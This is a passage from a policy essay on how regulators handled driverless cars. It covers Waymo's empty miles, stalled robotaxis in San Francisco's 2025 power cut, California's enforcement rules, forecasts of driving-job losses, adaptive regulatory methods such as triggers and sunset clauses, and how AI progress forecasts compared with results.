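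That figure was an assumption in their model, and they applied it to privately owned cars. They assumed automated taxis would add no extra travel, because a passenger pays for every trip. Driverless cars then arrived as taxis, which had worried them less, but these taxis still drove many miles without passengers.

Empty miles can be measured in California because its taxi regulator, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), requires companies to sort their miles into three kinds: waiting or repositioning with no ride assigned, driving to a passenger who has booked, and carrying that passenger. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) counted the first two kinds as empty and added up 86 million Waymo miles from the start of full commercial service to the end of 2025. Hubbard gives the figures for 2026.

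| Waymo in California | Share of miles with no passenger |
|---|---|
| August 2023, the first month | 64 percent |
| August 2023 to December 2025, overall | 46 percent |
| Second half of 2025 | 43 to 45 percent |
| April to June 2026 | 41.1 percent |
| July to September 2026 | 47.9 percent |

The share fell as the fleet grew, because a larger fleet is more likely to have a car near the next customer. The average wait between passengers was about 29 minutes over the whole period, but had fallen to about 18 by the end of 2025. In the summer of 2026, miles with no ride assigned rose by half in a single quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had grown faster than demand, that cars were preparing for new areas, or that the interruption of freeway service had left them poorly distributed. The state's data cannot separate these causes, and a single quarter is too short to establish a trend.

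Taxis and ride-hailing cars normally drive about half their miles without a passenger. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40 percent for Uber and Lyft, from research in which Alejandro Henao drove for both companies around Denver. The economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found in 2016 that ordinary taxis in Los Angeles and Seattle drove about 60 percent of their miles empty, compared with 36 to 45 percent for drivers on Uber's basic service. Streetsblog (2026) objected that robotaxis should do better, since one company controls the whole fleet and can plan its routes. So far, robotaxis have driven a smaller share of their miles empty than ordinary taxis and roughly the same share as Uber drivers.

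Whether robotaxis add traffic depends on what their passengers would have done otherwise. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's average ride carried a passenger 4.25 miles, and its cars drove about 3.9 empty miles per ride.

| What the passenger would have done instead | Miles driven that way | Miles driven by Waymo | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven their own car | 4.25 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Taken an Uber or Lyft that runs 40 percent empty | 7.1 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
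| Walked, cycled, taken a bus or stayed at home | 0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The table leaves out the miles drivers spend looking for parking, which would narrow the gap in the first row. Even so, a robotaxi adds traffic in every row, and adds the most when it draws people off the bus, so the planners were right that traffic would increase.

Robotaxis are still too few to cause the surge in traffic that the warnings forecast. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, and at its summer pace Waymo would cover about 0.04 percent of that. Its cars make up a much larger share of traffic in central San Francisco, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much they slow it down. The forecast surge also depended on cheap rides, and in 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost 30 to 40 percent more than an Uber or Lyft. If robotaxis become much cheaper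 than driving, it will be possible to test the warning properly.

### Charging for the road

Fulton and colleagues recommended lower fees for vehicles carrying more people, and heavy charges or restrictions on trips with nobody aboard. Fulton repeated in *Three Revolutions in Urban Passenger Travel* (2018) that policy should push people toward pooled rides. In October 2017 a coalition that included the National Association of City Transportation Officials published the *Shared Mobility Principles for Livable Cities*, which similarly called for fair user fees on all kinds of transport and for AVs in dense areas to operate only in shared fleets. Uber and Lyft signed the principles a few months later.

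The principle about fleets had an obvious appeal to companies that hoped to run them, but it targeted the wrong kind of sharing. In a shared fleet, different customers use the same car one after another. Traffic falls only if strangers ride together, and they rarely do. Waymo's cars have carried about 1.4 people per trip since 2023, including couples and families. Uber and Lyft suspended pooled rides in the pandemic, and Lyft ended them in 2023. Fulton and colleagues had called pooling perhaps the hardest of their three revolutions to achieve.

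San Francisco came closest to adopting the advice. In November 2019 its voters approved a tax on fares for rides that start in the city, at 3.25 percent for a private ride and 1.5 percent for a shared one. The measure covered driverless vehicles as well as ride-hailing companies. Cities have rarely written rules for robotaxis before they carried paying customers there, and this one needed no change when they did. But the discount for sharing is only 35 cents on a $20 ride, which is unlikely to persuade people to ride with a stranger. Companies also pay no tax on empty miles, because the tax applies only to fares.

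A charge on empty miles would be easy to collect, since companies already report them every quarter. At ten cents a mile, Waymo would have owed about $1.6 million for the summer of 2026, or 39 cents a ride. That would hardly change the fare, but it would give the company a reason to keep idle cars parked.

New York did more about traffic, for reasons unrelated to AVs. A 2019 state law authorized a charge on vehicles entering the busiest part of Manhattan to fund public transport. The city's transport authority began collecting it in January 2025 and reported about 11 percent fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year.

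The advice to charge everyone who drives in a crowded place held up. Such a charge would have limited robotaxi traffic if robotaxis had filled the streets in 2020, and it reduces ordinary traffic while they remain scarce. The think tank Eno's proposal to charge only AVs, by the mile, held up less well. With so few AVs, it would have raised little money for years, and it would have made them more expensive to use than human-driven cars, which crash more.

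### Stalled cars and fire engines

Cities complained about robotaxis long before the cars could affect traffic as a whole. According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC in January 2023 to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service. The authority cited 911 calls about erratic driving and about cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for anything from several minutes to hours. The reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice. The CPUC approved citywide service for Waymo and Cruise that August.

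The problem recurred on a much larger scale during the power cut of December 20, 2025, when Waymo's remote staff fell behind on the cars' requests for help. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) counted over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to go out and retrieve a car at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two themselves. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo's cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

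Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in AV safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the driving software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The risk in such an emergency matters more than the delays, because a fault shared by a whole fleet, unlike one driver's mistake, can block many streets just when fire engines need to get through.

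In March 2026, San Francisco supervisors questioned Waymo about robotaxis that had stalled during a power outage in December. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Deputy fire chief Pat Rabbitt said a firefighter had to deal with a Waymo that drove into an area the department had asked cars to avoid. Waymo accepted responsibility for poor communication and said it could now instruct the whole fleet at once, so that cars at traffic lights without power need not ask for help. It declined to tell the supervisors how many remote staff it had for each car, which they would need to know to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

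Planners said little about any of this in 2017. Their manifestos dealt mainly with how much road the cars would use, how fast they would go and who would control the curb. More useful advice would have been to require each company to show, before it expanded, how it would move its cars when many of them stopped at once.

### What cities could do about it

San Francisco could hold a hearing but could not give Waymo orders, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the CPUC issue the permits. Cities may only comment. When CPUC (2026) staff ruled on Waymo's request to expand in August, they attached interested parties' responses to the decision and approved the expansion.

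The city did control parking. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008. That is about $115 a ticket, a modest cost for a company of Waymo's size. Waymo received tickets nearly twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

Moving violations were harder, because California's traffic ticket system was designed for cars with drivers. When police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to cite. The Miami Herald (2026) wrote that driverless cars had "gotten away with it". The legislature had passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but it did not take effect until July 1, 2026.

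Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees a violation tells the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and either leaves it in the car with the registration papers or sends it to the company. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. A company that fails to do so can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

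The notice carries no fine, as Wheelfront points out. A Waymo that parks illegally in San Francisco therefore directly costs the company more than one that runs a red light. But fines would matter little to a company this large. Notices tell the agency that can take away the permit about each violation and let it look for patterns across cities, which fines might not do. This works only if the agency acts on what it reads, which NHTSA never did with the voluntary safety reports.

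California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes new powers for emergency services. A company must answer their calls within 30 seconds; one call during the power cut took almost an hour. Local emergency officials may declare a zone off limits, and the company must then direct its cars out within two minutes. That would have kept more cars from driving up to the two fires, but it would not have helped with cars that were already stuck waiting for a person to tell them how to proceed.

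The same rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, speed, area or weather instead of suspending it outright, and require companies to report their mileage and each time a car gets stuck. On November 17, 2026, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo responded by stopping freeway service nationwide, according to a report the same day (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Thirteen days later, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described recalls of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

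The freeway ban was far narrower than the suspension that ended Cruise's taxi service. Waymo kept running on city streets, where its record was good, so the state could act without shutting down the service. The power to impose a partial restriction like this would have been useful in 2020 and would have imposed no burden while there were few cars to restrict. Emergency zones pass the test too, because test cars were already getting in the way of emergency crews before there were taxis. California adopted both only after the problems had occurred.

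### Parking and public transport

Planners hoped that AVs would free up city land used for parking. Fulton and colleagues expected most of that gain only if people shared rides, because private cars would still need parking. That land has not been freed. Driverless taxis still make up only a fraction of taxi trips in California, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, and taxis make up a small share of all trips. Most robotaxi passengers who own a car still need somewhere to park it.

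Cities did relax their parking rules. San Francisco stopped requiring new buildings to include parking in 2018, Minneapolis followed in 2021 and Austin in 2023. Their main aims were to make housing cheaper and discourage driving. Unneeded parking is wasteful whoever drives the cars, so the policy held up even though AVs have not yet provided a reason for it.

The fear that robotaxis would take passengers from public transport is harder to judge, because the pandemic reduced ridership far more than any taxi could. American ridership collapsed in 2020 and had not fully recovered by 2025. San Francisco's Muni buses and trams record well over ten million boardings a month, while Waymo carried roughly two million people across California in September 2026. Some of them would otherwise have taken a bus, but there are too few to explain the fall in ridership. Advice to protect bus lanes and frequent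 service was sound in both scenarios, and the case for it grew stronger in December 2025, when stalled Waymos held up Muni passengers.

### The driving jobs

The most widely quoted forecast about work came from the Obama White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016). In it, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that AVs would threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs.

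The council listed occupations that consist mostly of driving, then judged the share of jobs at risk in each from job descriptions, case studies and surveys of the technology. Nearly all intercity bus driver jobs could be lost because the work is mostly driving, but the share was lower for school bus drivers because they also look after children, which a computer cannot do.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share at risk | Jobs at risk |
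|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80 to 100 percent | 1.34 to 1.68 million |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20 to 60 percent | 165,000 to 496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506,000 | 30 to 40 percent | 152,000 to 202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 90 to 100 percent | 328,000 to 364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60 to 100 percent | 109,000 to 181,000 |
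| City and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60 to 100 percent | 101,000 to 169,000 |

The White House said that its estimate of exposed jobs left out any new jobs and that the change might take "years or decades", but headlines tended to omit both caveats. The estimate gave no date, so it cannot have been wrong about timing.

Other studies produced very different estimates, largely because they counted different things. In 2017 the Center for Global Policy Solutions, a think tank, warned that a rapid transition would eliminate more than four million jobs. Economists at Goldman Sachs expected up to 300,000 job losses a year at the peak. The Commerce Department counted 15.5 million workers whose occupations AVs could affect, but only 3.8 million of them drove for a living. The rest, such as plumbers and home health aides, drove to their work and might benefit from a car that drove itself.

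Two studies from 2018 examined in more detail how the change would unfold. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who had worked as a trucker, expected trucks to drive themselves on highways between depots while people drove the local streets at each end. He estimated that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were at risk, and thought local driving jobs might grow. Economists working for Securing America's Future Energy, which campaigns for less dependence on oil, modeled a gradual spread of AVs and projected that it would raise national unemployment by at most 0.13 percentage points, with the peak in the late 2040s.

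The number of heavy truck drivers has grown so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over two million in 2023, more than a fifth above the 2015 figure. Their average pay rose from $20.43 an hour to about $27, slightly faster than prices. Trucking companies cut some jobs after 2022, when demand for freight weakened, but no driverless heavy truck hauled freight on a regular highway route until Aurora began in 2025.

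Self-driving cars have started to replace drivers in taxi work. Waymo gave roughly 90,000 rides a day in September 2026. If a full-time driver manages 16 rides in a shift, that is the work of about 5,600 drivers, or a little over one percent of the taxi and ride-hailing jobs that the White House thought at risk. This is an upper limit, because some passengers would not otherwise have taken an Uber. But the rides are concentrated in a few cities, where drivers may already feel the loss. Ride-hailing drivers and union members rallied outside the San Francisco hearing in March. One of them, Joseph Augusto, told Wang that he was not against the technology but wanted a say in how companies introduced it.

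Trucking may slowly follow. In April 2026 California lifted its ban on heavy driverless trucks. Companies must first test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 500,000 without one. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), the industry stresses that its trucks need no rest breaks and can run nearly around the clock, whereas federal rules limit a human driver to 11 hours at the wheel. One truck could therefore replace two or more drivers. Even a thousand such trucks would replace only about 0.1 percent of heavy truck drivers.

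Viscelli came closest to predicting the form driverless trucking would take, since Aurora's first route ran along the highway between Dallas and Houston. The White House also deserves some credit for predicting new work in supervising and repairing the machines. Waymo's remote staff, its technicians and the gig workers who shut its cars' doors do jobs of that kind, although nobody has counted how many there are or how the pay compares.

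### Help for people who lose their jobs

The White House recommended a stronger safety net, mainly because fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance. It did not recommend slowing the rollout of self-driving cars. It wanted every state to offer 26 weeks of benefits, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high, and to build larger reserves. It also proposed wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the lost pay of people who had to take a lower-paid job, and a sixfold increase in money for training.

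The advice on unemployment insurance held up better than almost any other from the period. The program pays when a job disappears, whatever the cause, so nobody needed to forecast which jobs would go or when. Truck drivers would have needed it if driverless trucks had arrived in 2020. Instead, the pandemic began that year, and more than 20 million Americans lost their jobs in a single month. Longer benefits lead some people to take longer to find work, and employers pay for the program through payroll taxes. These drawbacks matter for deciding how generous benefits should be, and they apply equally whether automation or a pandemic causes the job losses.

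Congress did not adopt the permanent reform. In 2020 it lengthened and raised unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people, but it let these changes lapse in September 2021. Iowa cut its maximum from 26 weeks to 16 in 2022, and Michigan restored its 26-week maximum in 2025.

Wage insurance fared worse, although the evidence for it improved. A small version already existed for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit, and found in 2024 that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. They estimated that the insurance paid for itself. But it was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the White House had suggested expanding to cover automation, and which stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

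The value of training depends much more on the forecast. A general increase in training funds would have helped many people. But a program that moved truck drivers into other work in 2017 because their jobs were expected to vanish would have taken them out of an occupation that added about 300,000 jobs by 2023.

Even the full set of reforms would have left out most ride-hailing drivers, because they are legally self-employed and ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover them. Robotaxis have begun to replace these drivers. The temporary program of 2020 showed that the government could pay such workers, though with considerable fraud and delay. A permanent program would need a way to decide when a person who sets their own hours has lost a job.

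## How can a rule be written when nobody knows when the technology will arrive?

Officials can run unemployment insurance without guessing when driverless trucks will come, but few rules for cars work that way. A testing center for driving software, for example, costs money from the day it opens but is useful only once companies have software to test. People who plan for floods and air pollution have worked on decisions with this kind of uncertain timing for decades, and most of their methods were published before 2016.

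### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not know what harm the technology will do. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become clear only as it comes into wide use and becomes part of social and economic life.

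*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the historian Peter Norton's account of how the American car industry persuaded cities in the 1920s to reorganize their streets around cars. People who crossed where they liked came to be called "jaywalkers". By the 1930s people generally understood that cars had priority on the street, and cities are still trying to reduce their dependence on cars.

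Robotaxis have been easier to control so far because one company owns each fleet and can change its software. Waymo installed its school bus fix in under two weeks, and it stopped freeway service nationwide on the day of California's freeway ban. A government would find it much harder to restrict millions of private cars whose owners had moved farther from work because they could sleep during the commute.

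Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling think people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect them. Because nobody could predict every mistake, he wanted governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply, to keep several technical options open, and to avoid depending on a few very large installations.

### Planning without a forecast

RAND researchers turned a similar idea into a method called robust decision making. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) defines "deep uncertainty" as a situation where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. Self-driving cars met all three conditions in 2016. Forecasters disagreed about whether households would own the cars, had no sound basis for estimating the probability of a 2020 arrival, and weighed road deaths against traffic differently.

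Analysts using this method first list the policies a government could adopt now, the uncertainties outside its control, and the measures different people would use to judge the result. They then use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or even millions of possible futures. When they find futures in which a promising policy does badly, they change the policy and test it again. The goal is a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in nearly all the futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

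In RAND's demonstration on economic growth and the environment, the analysts rejected several policies before finding one that worked. That policy set environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusted the measures for reaching them every year, within a limit on cost. The team then asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the policy against those too. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world.

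Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who wrote *The Enemy of Good*, also helped write *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), RAND's summary of the method. Their 500 scenarios for self-driving cars followed the same approach and show its main weakness, which is that a policy is robust only against the futures that somebody thought to include. Early introduction came out ahead largely because they assumed that cars improve faster in public use.

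Dutch water planners developed a version that puts more weight on the order of decisions. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) first estimate when each possible measure would stop meeting its goal, which they call its tipping point or "sell-by date". They then draw a map, like a metro map, that shows which measures officials can switch to when one reaches its limit. In one illustration, the current policy begins to fail after four years. One replacement lasts only about five more years, another lasts a century unless a particular scenario comes true, and two work in every scenario but have different costs and side effects.

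The plan also names signposts, the facts officials must track, and triggers, the values at which they take an action agreed in advance. The planners need only a rough date for each tipping point, for example "within 50 years, at earliest within 40 years, and at latest within 60". Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on a model of the Rhine delta. They accept that no single real plan can prove a planning method works, because nobody can run a rival plan beside it.

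Similar ideas had already reached the people debating self-driving cars. According to *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the International Risk Governance Council held a conference in January 2016, eight months before the federal policy came out, on regulation designed to change with the evidence. One session was about autonomous cars.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government must choose among three policies without knowing whether self-driving cars will arrive early, late or very late. It scores each result by the total harm, counting injuries, wasted money and delays to useful cars. The first policy is to build a full approval system now, in time for early arrival. The second is to wait. The third is to impose light duties now, such as reporting crashes and mileage, and to write stricter duties that take effect when a set trigger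 is met.

A policy's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest policy in that future. If the cars come very late, for example, building now costs 16 and waiting costs nothing, so building now has a regret of 16. The table gives each cost with its regret in parentheses.

| Policy | Early arrival | Late arrival | Very late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now for early arrival | 2 (0) | 10 (6) | 16 (16) | 16 |
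| Wait | 12 (10) | 6 (2) | 0 (0) | 10 |
| Light duties now, stricter ones at a trigger | 4 (2) | 4 (0) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| The same, but the trigger fires too late | 14 (12) | 4 (0) | 3 (3) | 12 |

An official who wants to minimize the largest regret should choose the trigger, although it has the lowest cost in only one of the three futures. But if the trigger fires too late, the cars spread under rules too weak for them, and early arrival costs 14 instead of 4. The largest regret then rises to 12, and waiting becomes the better choice. The trigger has some room for error, since the cost of early arrival would have to triple to 12 before waiting did as well.

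Comparing regrets makes sense only if nobody has a good idea how likely each future is, because the comparison ignores those likelihoods. An official who has ruled out very late arrival should build now if the chance of early arrival is above 75 percent, because building then costs less on average than a working trigger. An official who has ruled out early arrival should wait if the chance of very late arrival is above 40 percent. Between those views the trigger is the better choice, and the official does not have to settle on an exact probability to use it.

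### A bet on one radio

In December 2016 NHTSA proposed that every new car carry a short-range radio. Each car would broadcast its position, speed and direction about ten times a second, so that nearby cars could warn their drivers of vehicles they could not see. The U.S. Department of Transportation had written in its September policy that these radios could also improve the safety and performance of automated vehicles. NHTSA wanted carmakers to start fitting them around 2021. It estimated that they would cost roughly $135 to $300 per car and might eventually save about a thousand lives a year.

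The benefit depended on other people having the radio too. If a third of cars carry one, only about one encounter in nine is between two equipped cars. New cars make up about 6 or 7 percent of the American fleet each year, so buyers would have paid billions of dollars a year for a long time before most encounters involved two equipped cars. This dependence on other buyers was also the best argument for a mandate, since few people would choose to buy a radio that is useless until others buy it.

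NHTSA built the proposal around one technology, dedicated short-range communications, and would have allowed other radios only if they could exchange messages with radios that used it. The proposal then stalled. In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, gave 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for that technology to Wi-Fi and similar uses, and assigned the rest to a rival technology based on mobile phone networks. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023.

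A mandate adopted in 2017 might have saved the frequencies, because the commission justified its decision to take them away partly by how little they had been used. But every new car would then have carried the older radio, and switching to a better one would have become harder each year. The mandate was also poor preparation for self-driving cars. If they had arrived in 2020, hardly any other vehicle would have had a radio to send them signals, and the driverless service that Waymo did build relied on the cars' own sensors instead.

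Smaller projects were safer. Utah fitted some buses and snowplows with these radios so that traffic lights could stay green longer for them. This was useful with only a few dozen vehicles, and the state could replace the equipment if the technology changed.

### The promise to revise

In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation promised to revise its self-driving car policy about once a year, based on public comments and what companies had learned. It kept to that schedule for a little over four years.

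| Published | Months since the previous document | Effect on the safety guidance for companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016, the original policy | | Fifteen topics |
| September 2017, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* | 12 | Replaced it with twelve topics |
| October 2018, *Automated Vehicles 3.0* | 13 | Added to it, but left the twelve topics in place |
| January 2020, *Automated Vehicles 4.0* | 15 | None; it listed principles and federal programs |
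| January 2021, *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* | 12 | None; it described goals and work under way |
| September 2026, a national strategy | 68 | No binding obligations |

The department published new documents on time but replaced the guidance itself only once, after the change of administration in 2017. It finally had experience to learn from during the gap of more than five years, when Waymo grew from one metropolitan area to 14 cities and Cruise opened and collapsed.

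There is little evidence that agencies keep such promises. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American efforts to review existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered agencies to review their old rules, but only Bush's order, in 1992, produced a public account of what the agencies did. One of Bush's advisers still found it hard to name specific changes that resulted.

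NHTSA regularly studied whether its safety rules had worked, but its staff told McCray and colleagues that they knew of no case in which the agency had used a study to adjust a rule. The researchers called this "learning without changing".

Only five of the 32 efforts both committed an agency to reconsider a rule and gathered new evidence for it. The most developed was the Environmental Protection Agency's program for air pollution. Congress requires a scientific review of each air quality standard every five years, and a panel of outside scientists checks the evidence before officials decide. Congress also paid for a long research program on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The agency first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometers, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. It tightened some standards and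 relaxed others.

Even this agency missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after somebody sued and a court ordered them. The most useful lesson for car regulation is probably that people need to be able to enforce such deadlines in court. The 2016 promise of updates was part of a nonbinding policy, so nobody could sue the department when the updates stopped.

### Rules that expire

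A rule with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless officials renew it, which puts the burden on those who want to keep it. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation listed sunset clauses as a possible tool and suggested using them sparingly.

The caution was sensible, because setting an expiry date requires a forecast of when the technology will arrive. A rule for driverless cars that took effect in 2016 and lapsed after five years would have ended in 2021, when the public could ride in them in only one American metropolitan area. A better clause would count the five years from the cars' arrival, for example from the date when companies' cars have covered ten million miles without a driver.

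The effect of a sunset clause also depends on who benefits from the rule. Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, and the company has a strong incentive to remind NHTSA before then. If a rule that protects pedestrians lapses, the people it protected may never notice. Sunset clauses are therefore safer for permissions than for protections. NHTSA's crash reporting order is a protection, and it expires in April 2028. The agency plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, which would remove the risk that nobody renews it.

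### How a trigger can fail

Companies change their behavior to stay under regulatory thresholds. French firms have to follow many additional labor rules once they have 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many firms stay just below that size.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. It argued that the cars did not count as autonomous because a person had to monitor them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and that quick response mattered as much as the wording of its rule. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg fifteen months later.

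Mileage is harder to dispute than a definition, but companies can choose easy miles. The million test miles that California requires of driverless trucks mean little if a company drives most of them on quiet highways in good weather. The state has to check that the test routes resemble the ones the trucks will drive.

A trigger can also be tied to the wrong form of the technology. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation defined "deployment" as the operation of an automated vehicle by members of the public who do not work for its maker. Waymo operates its own taxis, and its customers only ride in them. If the department had made its safety letter compulsory at "deployment", Waymo could have argued that it had not reached it, even with thousands of driverless cars on the road. A trigger based on sales to consumers would have had the same flaw. A trigger based on miles driven on public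 roads with nobody at the wheel would have worked for taxis, private cars and trucks.

The trigger has to be met early enough for the rule to matter. If a service doubles in size every D months and a rule takes L months to put in force, the service will have grown to 2^(L/D) times its size by the time the rule takes effect. Waymo gave 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and about 630,000 in September 2026, according to an estimate from California's data, so it doubled roughly every nine months. The House truck bill allows two years to write a federal standard, and in that time Waymo's service would have grown about sixfold. Officials therefore have to set the trigger very low or write the rule beforehand.

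Some harms develop too fast for a rule to wait for any trigger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a pandemic. Closing borders works best before anyone has complete information and may be useless afterward. Crashes of individual cars give more warning, because they happen one at a time while the fleet is still small. A fault that stops a whole fleet at once, as in San Francisco's power cut, may not give that warning, so the duty to prepare for it has to apply from the start.

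Finally, officials can act on a signpost only if they can see it. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck crossing the highway. The state highway patrol blamed the truck driver, and NHTSA concluded that Brown should have seen the truck in time. The NTSB found that his hands had been off the wheel for 37 of the 37 and a half minutes he spent on Autopilot. Its staff could tell that the car had not detected the truck, but the data were "not sufficient to let us know why". In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe calls this a "privatization of learning", in which the company improves its software after a crash and the public learns little. A government that wants to adjust its rules to the evidence must first require companies to provide it, which is why the light duties in the invented example begin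 at once.

### Certainty and excuses

Companies often object that they cannot plan around rules that may change. This is a fair objection to a promise of regular revision, since a company that builds cars to this year's guidance cannot know what next year's will require. A trigger is more predictable because the company can read the later rule in advance and knows from its own records how close it is to the threshold. A trigger would also have been easier to plan around than what companies got, which included Zoox's two-year dispute with NHTSA and the European Commission's missed deadline for rules on larger fleets. It still leaves the date uncertain, and it gives a company just below the threshold some reason to grow more slowly.

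The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) objects instead that American car regulation already adapts well. In 1991, NHTSA first asked what safety standards electric cars might need. It proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010. Software can change within days, so a detailed standard would be out of date or hold back improvements. The Center prefers to rely on recalls.

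That is a good argument against writing detailed engineering standards early, and against any trigger that merely starts work on such standards. It is a weaker argument against simple duties. Nobody needs nineteen years of testing before requiring a company to report its mileage, keep its crash data, carry insurance or stop its cars when ordered to. Recalls also depend on someone noticing the fault, and mandatory reports make that more likely.

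The most serious objection is that officials can call a policy adaptive when they mean to do nothing. For example, NHTSA promised in 2020 to reconsider compulsory self-assessments once developers agreed more on how to evaluate them. The agency did not say how much agreement would be enough or who would judge, so it could never be held to the promise. Kolt and colleagues found a similar gap in prominent frameworks for governing AI, which allow for changes but do not specify what information would prompt them. They still think some flexibility is useful, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency.

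Policymakers can check a rule's design by asking what happens if officials do nothing further. A promise to review leaves the old rule in place, a sunset clause ends it, and a trigger brings the stricter rule into effect, provided that the law already contains it. In 2016 the department could have set a number of driverless miles at which its safety letter would become compulsory. That would have required a binding order, because companies could have ignored a trigger in voluntary guidance as easily as they ignored the letter.

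## What carries over to AI policy, and what does not?

A trigger guards against forecasts that are too early as well as forecasts that are too late. Nearly all the forecasts about self-driving cars were too early, including those from carmakers, investors and officials. But most people who forecast AI progress in 2025 and 2026 underestimated it. An official whose only lesson from self-driving cars was to distrust early dates would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

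### Forecasts that came true early

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
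|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
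| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The car executives did far worse. Rodney Brooks scored all 18 of their promises whose deadlines had passed as failures.

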